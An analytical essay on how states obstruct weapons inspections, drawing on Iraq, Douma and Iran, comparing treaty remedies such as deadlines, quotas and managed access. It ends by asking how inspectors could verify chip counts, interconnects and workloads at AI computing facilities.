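$$P(\text{cheat} \mid \text{delay}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.06}{0.24} = 25\%.$$

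One delay has raised the probability of cheating from 10% to 25%. That is a good reason to ask for another inspection, but three out of four states that delay are honest, because honest states were far more common to begin with. Prompt access is also evidence, though weaker. In this example, 40 cheats and 720 honest states grant access at once, so prompt access lowers the probability of cheating to about 5%.

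How much a delay reveals depends on the ratio between the two rates of delay, which here is 60 to 20, or three. If the ratio were one, inspectors would learn nothing from a delay.

Repeated delays may add little evidence, because the same cause can produce all of them. An honest state with a secret in the basement will delay every time inspectors ask to see the basement. If the 180 honest states that delayed would always do so, and so would the 60 cheats, the probability that a state is cheating is still 25% after its tenth delay. If each delay were instead independent of the earlier ones, with the same rates, a second delay would raise the probability to 50% and a third to 75%.

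Penalties can make delays less common and make each one stronger evidence of cheating. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 states are cheating, and that a firm deadline makes most honest states cooperate. Only 5% of honest states still delay, compared with 40% of cheats, who have more to lose from inspection. Then 45 honest states and 40 cheats delay, so the probability that a delaying state is cheating is 47%.

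Nobody has measured these rates for real states, and inspectors rarely deal with a random sample. Inspectors can still ask whether an honest state in the same position, at the same site, would also have delayed. The answer differed between Iraq, Syria and Iran.

### Iraq, 1991 to 1998

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, which shared the inspections with the IAEA. Iraq obstructed the inspections almost from the start. In September 1991, Iraqi guards kept a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not give back documents about a secret nuclear weapons programme. In July 1992, inspectors waited outside the agriculture ministry for more than two weeks. When a team finally got in, it found nothing relevant. After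 such a long wait, this could mean either that Iraq had moved the files or that there had never been any.

Suspicion was justified in those years, because Iraq concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Coe and Vaynman stress that the defection followed a family quarrel, so the inspectors' success depended a lot on luck.

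According to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, Iraq then suspended its programmes by 1996 at the latest, but it continued to obstruct inspections. Coe and Vaynman find that almost all the obstructed visits were to places connected with Saddam's personal safety, above all his palaces and the Special Security Office. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In recordings that American forces later captured, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

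The Special Security Office guarded Saddam and hid weapons programmes. Inspectors could not check whether it had stopped hiding weapons programmes without also learning about how it guarded him, so Iraq would have kept them out whether or not it had weapons. Suppose that an Iraq with weapons would have obstructed a palace visit 90% of the time, and an Iraq without them 80%. Someone who had put the chance that Iraq had weapons at 50% should then have raised it to only 53% after seeing obstruction.

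Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, reported to the Security Council on 15 December 1998 that Iraq had not cooperated fully and that his teams could not do their disarmament work. The inspectors left the next day, just before American and British bombing began, and UN inspectors did not return until November 2002. Butler's report was about access, and it was correct. Senior American officials went further and took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might be protecting himself.

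American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They had little direct evidence, but gave this little weight because they knew that Iraq was good at hiding things. But a search is not really a test if finding nothing never lowers the probability of guilt. The Iraq Survey Group found no banned weapons programmes after the invasion, though it concluded that Saddam had planned to restart them once the UN lifted its sanctions.

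That plan weakens Coe and Vaynman's claim that, without the danger to the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. A ruler who means to rebuild his arsenal might not want permanent inspectors, however discreet. Other researchers think Saddam kept up doubt about his weapons to deter Iran, an explanation Coe and Vaynman reject. The recordings and the pattern of blocked sites support Coe and Vaynman's account of what worried him most, but do not rule out the other motives.

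### Douma, April 2018

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in an apparent gas attack on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus that Syrian government forces were about to capture. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent a fact-finding team, but the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian targets on 14 April, before the team reached Damascus later that day.

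Douma was a short drive from Damascus, but Syrian and Russian officials told the inspectors that they could not yet guarantee the team's safety. The OPCW's director-general told its Executive Council on 16 April that the officials had offered to bring 22 witnesses to Damascus instead. A UN security team then went to check the route and the sites. It met a large crowd at one place and gunfire at another, which delayed the visit again. The inspectors entered Douma on 21 April, a week after reaching Damascus and two weeks after the attack.

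The American ambassador to the OPCW said that Russians might have tampered with the site, which Russia denied. The inspectors did lose some evidence because of the delay. Residents had already buried the dead, so the team could not examine any bodies, and chlorine gas disperses quickly. But two gas cylinders were still there, and the team could collect samples and interview witnesses.

In March 2019 the fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. In January 2023 an OPCW investigation team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people it identified. Syria and Russia maintained that the attack was staged, and two former inspectors disputed the 2019 report. The 2023 team investigated the staging claim and found no evidence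 to support it.

The delay was poor evidence of Syria's guilt, even though Syria was guilty on those findings. Syrian forces had only just taken the town, the security team did come under fire, and an innocent government might also have needed a week to make the visit safe. The offer of witnesses in Damascus is more suspicious, since it let the host influence whom the inspectors met, but a nervous innocent host could have made the same offer. The OPCW's case rested on the cylinders, the samples and the witnesses. If the delay had lasted long enough for somebody to remove the cylinders, the inspectors would have had more reason to be suspicious but much less evidence.

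### Iran since 2023

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several IAEA inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said they made up about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. He condemned the decision but acknowledged that Iran's safeguards agreement formally allowed it. Iran said it was responding to what it called political misuse of the agency's board by the United States, Britain, France and Germany.

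A state would bar the most knowledgeable inspectors first whether it wanted to hide something or to make a protest felt, so its choice of whom to bar does not reveal its motive. Other inspectors kept working, and in November 2024 the IAEA (2024) still described Iran's enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz as under regular inspection.

Those inspections stopped during the war of June 2025, at first because of the fighting rather than Iranian obstruction. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA itself halted the work and withdrew its inspectors for their safety, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

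Inspectors' access then changed with political events. Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in Cairo on 9 September 2025. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities by 19 November. On 20 November the agency's 35-country Board of Governors passed a resolution asking for reports on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency again stopped work. Its inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant for three days in June. They had no access to any declared facility between that visit and the September board meeting, according to a joint statement by France, Germany, Britain and the United States, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026).

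Little had changed by November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Grossi told the board inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter, and that the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". The governments repeated the agency's view that inspectors had no technical reason not to return to the bombed sites.

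Iran has given several reasons for refusing access. In February it told the agency that normal inspections were impractical under attack and threat of attack, and inconsistent with its security. On 15 November its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would get no access until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met. He also suggested that the agency probably wanted access to find out how well American weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). Four days later Iran's ambassador to the agency said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

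The worry about the bombed sites is credible, because the attackers would learn from an inspector's report what had survived and might bomb it again. This is an extreme case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

Iran's limits on access to undamaged sites are harder to explain. The agency lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not affect, including small research reactors and a waste store. A report on those would contain nothing about American bombs. Iran might fear that a visit would help someone choose new targets, but it let inspectors into many of these places in the autumn of 2025, after the first attacks. It then ended the Cairo agreement on the day of a hostile vote, and it now attaches conditions to access. This looks like leverage or retaliation, as well as real fear for its security.

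None of this shows that Iran is innocent. The strongest grounds for suspicion predate the bombing or have little to do with the refusals. On 12 June 2025 the board had already found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade, when the attacks began. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) says there is no credible civilian reason for so much. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of this uranium, and asked to check the tunnels. Iran replied that the tunnels had been illegally attacked.

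The board can act on non-compliance without deciding what is in the tunnels. In its June 2025 resolution, it said that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, which leaves open whether Iran has diverted any. But the board treated Iran's failure to cooperate as a breach in itself, so the finding of non-compliance stands without proof that Iran is hiding a weapon.

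The agency's statute required the board to report such a finding to the Security Council, but the board delayed for more than a year to give Iran more time. It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Iran had meanwhile suffered two wars and the return of UN sanctions. Threats of further punishment may work badly on a government that says it is keeping inspectors out because of the last attack.

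The delay is destroying information, whatever its motive. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the war and has not been able to track it since. If inspectors return and find less, they will need to determine whether the bombs buried or scattered the rest or Iran moved it, and this will get harder the longer they wait.

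## Which rules limit obstruction, and what do they cost?

Treaty drafters have used deadlines to set when a delay becomes a breach, and other rules to let the work continue when one party will not help. These rules have drawbacks, and the strongest may drive a party out of the agreement.

### Deadlines

A deadline answers the slow escort, the long briefing and the argument at the gate. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the treaty's verification annex, sets one for nearly every stage of a challenge inspection. These are the limits for a site that the host has never declared:

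| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Host learns which site the team wants | At least 12 hours before the team lands |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Within 12 hours of landing |
| Host accepts the requested boundary or proposes another | Within 24 hours of landing |
| Host brings the team to the boundary | Within 36 hours of landing |
| Talks about the boundary end | 72 hours after the team reaches it |
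| Team gets inside | Within 108 hours of landing |
| Inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |

A host can therefore have five days (12 hours plus 108) between learning which site the inspectors want and letting them in. That is long enough to empty a small laboratory, so the host has to record the traffic and the team then watches the exits. The team may search departing lorries, within limits, but not people or their private cars. For most sites the host has already declared, the wait after landing is much shorter, at most 24 hours to reach the boundary and three for a briefing.

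The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) allows more time. The inspectors must land within six days of the request. They must start work within another 72 hours, according to the treaty's protocol, published by the CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that is preparing for the treaty to take effect. A delay of up to nine days matters less here because a host cannot remove the cavity left by an underground explosion.

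Both sets of host deadlines start when the team lands, so a government can still delay inspectors before then. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that 51 of the convention's 193 parties had not named a point of entry for inspectors by the end of May 2025. Parties must also give inspectors two-year visas, and 20 had sent incomplete visa information or none. Most of these governments are probably not obstructing anyone, since neglect of this paperwork is so common, but one that wanted to delay a team could use the same gaps.

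### Inspections that go ahead by default

A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when it passes without agreement. If the host and the team have not agreed on the boundary after 72 hours, the host's version becomes final. The host's advantage is limited because its version must enclose the whole of the area requested, and it must still give the team access to that area.

The default matters more when other governments vote on whether an inspection should happen. Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Members may vote to stop it only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Abstaining or missing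 the meeting therefore has the same effect as voting to let the inspection go ahead.

Under the test-ban treaty, an abstention counts against an inspection. At least 30 of the council's 51 members must vote for the inspection within 96 hours, so it fails if 22 abstain. Under the chemical convention, an abstention helps an inspection go ahead, because stopping it takes 31 votes.

Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection needs approval to start but then continues by default. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days of approval, and they continue unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to end the visit. A suspected state's friends therefore have their best chance of stopping an inspection before it is approved.

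Easy approval invites nuisance requests. Under the chemical convention, the Council considers whether a state that makes an abusive request should pay some of the costs. The test-ban treaty goes further and lets its council suspend the state's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. Under that treaty, a state also does not have to accept two inspections at once. An inspection can last 130 days with an extension, so a second one might have to wait more than four months. The test-ban treaty's rules have never been used because it has not entered into force.

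### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, but according to the OPCW no government has ever requested a challenge inspection, so its default rule, the best available, has never been tested against a hostile host.

FDD (2021), a memo from a Washington think tank that campaigns for a hard line on Russia and Iran, notes that the organisation's director-general has no authority to ask for an investigation of a suspicious site. Only a government can make the accusation. It must name the place, describe the suspected breach and supply the information behind its concern, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If the team then finds nothing, the accuser has embarrassed itself and the suspect can cite the report in its defence for years.

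Governments also had less confrontational options. UNIDIR (2023) explains that the convention lets them weigh the political consequences of a formal procedure against informal measures, and that the OPCW did not label many administrative failures "non-compliance" because it wanted to avoid animosity. This is only a partial explanation, since a late declaration is much less serious than a hidden arsenal. For more serious cases, governments requested missions under other provisions and decisions. The OPCW lists such operations in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

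The right to request an inspection might still deter cheating, because a government planning a secret plant has to consider that inspectors could arrive within days. But each year without a request makes that threat a little less believable.

### Iran's 24 days

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, known as the JCPOA, tried to stop Iran from stalling over places it had not declared. The text in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) sets out the procedure:

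1. The IAEA tells Iran why it is concerned about a place and asks for an explanation. This step has no time limit.
2. If the explanation does not satisfy the agency, it requests access in writing, which starts the clock. Iran may propose another way to settle the matter, and the two sides have 14 days to agree.
3. If they fail, a Joint Commission has up to seven days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by at least five votes out of eight.
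4. Iran has three more days to carry the solution out.

The members of the JCPOA's Joint Commission were Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Under the agreement's *Annex 4 Joint Commission*, they had to meet within three days of a request about access. The five Western members could outvote Iran, China and Russia, so Iran had no veto. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* notes that the commission could choose a solution other than giving the inspectors access.

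Critics thought 24 days was far too long. How much the wait matters depends on what the host has to remove. Uranium leaves traces that are hard to clean out of a building, while a few computers can be removed in an afternoon.

The Western members lost their five-vote majority when the United States left the agreement in 2018, and would then have needed the vote of Russia or China. The time limit also applied only to requests that the IAEA made under this procedure. In January 2020 the agency used its ordinary safeguards powers to ask for visits to two sites, and Iran did not agree until August.

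### Sanctions that return unless somebody stops them

A deadline has little effect if missing it brings no penalty, and on the Security Council a state friendly to the offender can usually veto one. The 2015 resolution avoided this problem by changing what the Council votes on.

Any state still in the agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If no member had proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. Without such a resolution, the old sanctions applied again at midnight after the thirtieth day. Russia could veto a resolution that punished Iran, but it could not use its veto to stop the old sanctions from returning, because they returned unless the Council adopted a resolution.

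France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted and nine voted against, so no member needed to use a veto. Russia and China also failed to postpone the deadline, and, as the procedure's drafters intended, six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force on the night of 27 September.

The return of UN sanctions did not bring the inspectors back to Iran. Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat returning sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments, and the UN Security Council had noted this warning in its resolution. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions. The three governments that triggered the sanctions had little room to wait, because the procedure for restoring them was due to lapse on 18 October 2025. Such a threat stops working once it is carried out,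 so Iran then had one less reason to cooperate.

### A fixed number of visits

If every visit needs approval, a party can dispute each one. A quota fixes the number of visits in advance, so the inspecting side can use them without proving a suspicion or winning a vote, and the host knows the maximum it must accept.

The hard part is agreeing on the number of inspections. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than estimates from seismic experts. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, so compromising on five would not have been enough to produce a treaty.

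A simple calculation shows what was at stake. Suppose that instruments record 50 suspicious tremors a year, that four of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose at random which ones to visit. The chance of visiting at least one test is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{46}{3}}{\binom{50}{3}} \approx 23\%$$

with three visits and about 46% with seven. Real inspectors would have chosen better than at random, but the tremor counts here are invented and the Americans of 1963 did not know the true ones either. Seven visits would have been roughly twice as good as three, and a determined opponent could have called both inadequate.

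New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places with only non-deployed ones. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before pausing them in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

Inspections under New START never resumed. In August 2022 Russia withdrew its sites from inspection, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from working on equal terms, which the United States denied. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For almost six years each side was entitled to 18 visits a year and made none. A quota ends arguments about whether a particular visit is justified, but it cannot make a state admit inspectors.

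New START set a maximum number of inspections, which protects the host. For joint teams clearing ships, a minimum is more useful. If the Istanbul agreement had required each delegation to staff, say, eight teams a day, Russia could not have treated a fourth team as a favour.

### Inspectors approved in advance

The test-ban protocol tightens the INF Treaty's system of approving inspectors before they travel. According to the text from the CTBTO, a state accepts everyone on the list of inspectors to whom it does not object within 30 days. It may object later, but the objection takes another 30 days to take effect. Once a state has received notice of an inspection, it may not ask for the removal of anyone on that team.

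A state can still obstruct more slowly by striking out inspectors' names between inspections, as Iran did in 2023 with the IAEA's most experienced people. If objections leave too few inspectors, the test-ban protocol refers the problem to the executive council but does not restore the names. The 2015 agreement with Iran instead set a target of 130 to 150 approved inspectors within nine months, and Iran was to issue them long-term visas. A large pool makes each objection less harmful, though striking out the few specialists in one subject would still do harm.

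Both the chemical and the test-ban treaties also bar citizens of the accusing and accused states from the team. A rival therefore can't slow the team from within, but the accuser can't have its own officer inspect the site. The treaties let the accuser send an observer instead. The host may refuse the observer, but the inspectors must then record the refusal in their report.

### Replacing an absent member

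A substitution rule lets a joint team work without an absent member, or lets a neutral party fill the empty seat.

Letting a neutral party fill empty seats can more than double the number of teams. In the earlier example, four parties offer 3, 10, 10 and 12 inspectors, and each team needs one inspector from each party, so they can form only three teams. If the party with 12 is neutral and may also fill the seats that the smallest contingent leaves empty, they can form seven. Seven teams need seven neutral inspectors in their own seats and four as substitutes, which makes 11. An eighth team would raise the total to 13, one more than the neutral party has.

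The obvious precedent is the UN and Turkish teams that inspected the ships queued at Istanbul in the autumn of 2022. The agreement had no substitution rule, so the teams were improvising and Russia could dispute what they did. PortNews' *Russia warns UN about its intention to inspect dry cargo vessels* (2022) quotes Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador to the UN, telling the Security Council that the deal "must not be implemented without Russia". He said Russia did not consider decisions taken without it binding and could not let ships pass without inspecting them itself.

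A written rule would have removed the legal half of that argument, since Russia would have agreed to the substitutes beforehand. The other half would still have applied, because the Russian navy could stop a ship no matter who had inspected it.

Substitution also makes mistakes and bias harder to correct. If the absent party had a genuine worry about weapons in a ship's hold, the substitute inspector might not know what to look for, or might be biased. Sharing the reports, as the UN offered to do at Istanbul, only partly solves this.

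### A party that loses its veto may leave

The main objection to substitutes, majority votes and reversed defaults is that states may not accept them. A state that expects to lose under these rules may refuse to sign, or sign and later withdraw, so a slow inspection system might be better than none.

Whether a party leaves after losing its veto should depend on what it gets by leaving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a party values an agreement at 10 with a veto and at 6 without one. If its departure would wreck the agreement and be worth 7 to it, it leaves when it loses the veto. If the others could carry on without it, so that leaving would be worth only 2, it stays. Removing a veto could therefore be safe in one agreement and destroy another.

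Russia has no veto at the OPCW and has lost important votes there. In 2018 the members voted to have the organisation identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. That decision led to the investigation team that later reported on Douma. Russia called the decision illegitimate, partly because only 82 of the 193 members had voted for it (Orakhelashvili, 2020). In 2023 Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council for the first time, according to FDD (2024), which credits voting rules that let strong majorities overcome obstruction.

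Russia stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which still had 193 parties in December 2025, according to SIPRI. Leaving would have looked like an admission of guilt and would not have stopped the other members from working. FDD complains that the members had still imposed no consequences on Russia for using chemical weapons, so staying also did Russia little harm.

In Istanbul, Russia had much more to gain by leaving, but it returned in November 2022, four days after suspending its participation. The substitutes may have shown it that a boycott would fail. But Türkiye was mediating, and Russia said it had received Ukrainian guarantees about the corridor, so it may have returned for those reasons instead.

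Russia left for good in July 2023, even though it still had its veto. Letting a party obstruct does not guarantee that it will stay, which weakens the objection, though Russia might have left sooner under stricter rules.

Ukraine then found a way to export without Russia's permission. In August 2023 it opened a route along the western coast of the Black Sea into the waters of Romania and Bulgaria, both NATO members. Russia had warned that it would treat ships bound for Ukrainian ports as possible carriers of military cargo. On 13 August a Russian patrol ship fired warning shots at the *Sukru Okan*, a cargo ship heading for a Ukrainian port on the Danube, and Russian sailors boarded it. Three days later the container ship *Joseph Schulte*, which had been stuck in Odesa since the invasion, left along the new route. Other ships followed, and CSIS reported that Ukraine's exports grew.

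Despite Nebenzia's warning, Russia did not stop most of these voyages, because Ukrainian missiles and naval drones had made the western Black Sea dangerous for Russian warships. Russia also gave up its chance to inspect the ships, although it had claimed to need inspections for its security.

The route was difficult for Ukraine to use because Russia kept bombing the ports and ships needed insurers willing to cover a war zone. A country without such weapons, or without friendly waters next door, could not have copied it. Still, having an alternative that needs nobody's consent weakens the other side's veto. If Ukraine had had this route in the autumn of 2022, it would have been in a far better position to refuse a limit of three inspection teams.

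### Managed access

Managed access is a way to deal with a host that keeps inspectors out because of unrelated secrets. The annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention allows more than shrouds and darkened screens. A host can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so that inspectors do not learn a company's recipe. In exceptional cases, it can let only one inspector into a room.

The host must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid is harmless. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Under the annex, the host may not use these rights to conceal a violation, and the inspectors must assess in their report how much access and cooperation they got.

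Random choice is probably the cleverest of these methods. Suppose a site has 20 rooms, two of which contain evidence, and the host lets the inspectors choose any five. They have a 45% chance of entering at least one of the two:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{18}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}} \approx 45\%.$$

The host exposes only a quarter of its rooms, but it can't know beforehand which ones. The method fails if the host can move the evidence after it learns which rooms were chosen.

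Managed access gives a dishonest host something new to argue about, because the two sides must negotiate which places the team may enter and what it may do there. Nobody on site can decide whether the host's effort is "reasonable". Once the team is inside, a long argument over access to one room also uses up part of the 84 hours it has for the inspection. The inspectors can record a refusal, but the Executive Council judges it later, and the room may have changed considerably by then.

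### Cameras and seals

Instruments reduce how much information inspectors lose when they miss a visit. A camera records who moved what, and a seal shows whether somebody has opened a container. If both are intact, inspectors who arrive a month late can still determine what happened during that month.

The 2015 agreement let the IAEA use instruments that measure uranium enrichment as it happens and electronic seals that transmit their status. Iran also accepted continuous monitoring, for 15 years for its stored centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and for 20 years for the equipment used to make centrifuge parts. Inspectors could visit the relevant buildings at Natanz daily on request.

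But the equipment stands on the host's land and runs on the host's electricity. The agreement also had the measurements sent to the agency's workspace at each nuclear site, so an inspector might still have to enter the site to read them. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras, and nobody could later reconstruct what they would have recorded.

When a camera fails, the inspectors at least know when and where it happened, which is more than they learn from a vague excuse. The host could disable a camera and blame a power cut, but it has less to gain from this if the parties have agreed on what must follow any camera failure, such as a visit within a day.

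### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Obstruction it answers | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Slow escorts and long talks | Chemical convention: inside within 108 hours of landing | The host can use every hour, and the clock may start late |
| Inspection by default | Blocked approval | Chemical convention: 31 of 41 votes needed to stop it | No government has requested one |
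| Vote on disputed access | Endless negotiation with the host | Iran, 2015: five of eight votes, 24 days | The majority vanished when the United States left |
| Automatic penalty | A friend's veto over punishment | UN sanctions on Iran, 2025 | Works once, and may end cooperation |
| Quotas | Disputes about each visit | New START: 18 a year | Useless if the host admits nobody |
| Pre-approved inspectors | Rejection at the border | Test-ban protocol: silence is consent after 30 days | The host can strike out names between visits |
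| Substitution | Absent team members | Istanbul, autumn 2022 | The absent party may reject the results or leave |
| Managed access | Refusal because of unrelated secrets | Chemical convention: shrouds, limited analysis, random choice | Adds another negotiation |
| Cameras and seals | Missed or late visits | Iran, 2015 | The host can remove them |

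## What could inspectors check at a large computing facility?

Deadlines and default approvals can get inspectors into a data centre, but the visit is of little use unless they can check something that matters. The rows of cabinets look the same whether the chips inside are being used to train a banned model or to answer customers' questions.

A state could declare where its facilities are, how many AI chips each one holds, how the chips are connected and what they have been computing. It could also declare that it has no other facilities. These claims are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to check. Inspectors can confirm a facility's location by going there, but visits to declared facilities can't show that no others exist.

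### Where the facilities are

To check the location of a declared facility, inspectors need only the right to enter the site and a satellite positioning receiver. They cannot be sure the computers will stay there, because the host can move them by lorry the day after the inspectors leave.

Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. Computers at known places would send the chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond must come from within 150 km. A host can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem further away. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key to identify itself. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that somebody who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. They think the method probably needs chips that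 are harder to tamper with, whereas visits could begin at once.

### How many chips they hold

The host would give inspectors a list with the model, serial number and rack position of every chip. The inspectors would pick chips from the list and ask to see them. They would need to enter the server halls and have computers opened, which may mean switching them off, but they would not need to see code or data.

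The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report suggests that inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras almost immediately with current technology. The institute wants governments to halt or limit AI development, so it has an interest in finding that they could verify an agreement to do so, though counting labelled objects requires little new technology.

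Inspectors don't have to check every chip. Suppose the host declares 100,000 chips, and 1% of them are missing or are really something else. Each random pick has a 99% chance of landing on a genuine chip, so the chance that 300 picks turn up at least one problem is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

The size of the facility hardly affects this result. With 10,000 chips and 1% missing, 300 checks again have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The share of chips missing matters much more. If only 100 of the 100,000 chips are missing, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and inspectors need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance.

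Whether 1% is the right share to look for depends on what the missing chips could do. The training run in the earlier example took 10,000 chips 90 days, so the 1,000 missing chips would need 900 days to complete it.

The calculation also assumes that each pick is independent, but chips sit together in computers called servers, often eight to a server. If the host has removed whole servers, checking 300 chips by opening 38 servers counts as only 38 picks, and the chance of finding a gap is $1 - 0.99^{38}$, or 32%. To get 95%, the inspectors must visit 300 different servers, although they need to check only one chip in each.

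To detect missing chips, inspectors must pick entries from the list of declared chips and then look for those chips, because a random selection from the racks can't include a missing one. To find undeclared chips, they must pick positions on the floor and check whether the chips there are on the list. A label is weak evidence in either case, since anyone can print one, so inspectors would also want to read the chip's electronic identity and run a short speed test.

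If the host chooses the sample, it can take every chip from its 99,000 genuine ones. The chance of finding a problem then falls from 95% to zero, whether the inspectors see 300 chips or 50,000.

Partial control over which chips are checked can be just as useful to the host. If the host is allowed to declare a tenth of the hall too sensitive to enter, it can leave all the gaps from missing chips there, and checks elsewhere will not find them. Advance notice also helps the host. If 1% of the chips are missing, a random sample of 300 will include three of them on average, so a host that learns the serial numbers two days early has to borrow only about three chips to pass.

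The host may suspect that the inspectors are only pretending to choose at random and are looking for a particular machine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin-flip protocol to solve a similar problem in a monitoring device. Each side commits to a secret number, both then reveal their numbers, and a computer combines the two. Neither side can control the result, so the same method could choose the serial numbers.

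After the first count, seals on the racks and cameras at the doors could show whether chips have moved between visits. But technicians would have to break seals every day to make repairs. From Meta's figures for a large training run, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip operation, which would mean 48 a day in a facility with 100,000 chips. Not every failure would require replacing a chip, but a host could use the frequent repairs to remove working chips unless the inspectors also counted the broken ones.

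### How the chips are connected

A large training run divides its calculations among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. Inference, or running a finished model to answer requests, needs much less traffic between groups of chips. Inspectors could therefore check the cables and network switches to help judge whether a facility could support large training runs.

Inspectors could compare the host's network plans with the actual cables. Scher and Thiergart would also let them enforce a limit on connection speed. In one example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry text answers but not the updates that chips exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access, monitoring and only minor changes to existing technology, and that inspectors would not have to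 see any code.

The host could re-cable the hall after the inspectors leave, so this check also needs cameras or repeat visits. Better training methods could weaken it as well. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train large models across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency. If that happens, inspectors would have to set the limit lower, and it might start to interfere with permitted work.

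Inspectors could also compare the building's electricity and cooling capacity with the number of chips declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model a single chip board and its overhead as drawing up to 1.1 kilowatts. At that rate, 100,000 chips need about 110 megawatts. If a building with 100,000 declared chips has electricity and cooling for 220 megawatts, it could support twice as many, although the owner may be planning to expand.

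### What the chips were used for

Most of the 2026 prototypes try to tell training from inference, since an agreement might limit one and leave the other alone.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their program sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models new to it.

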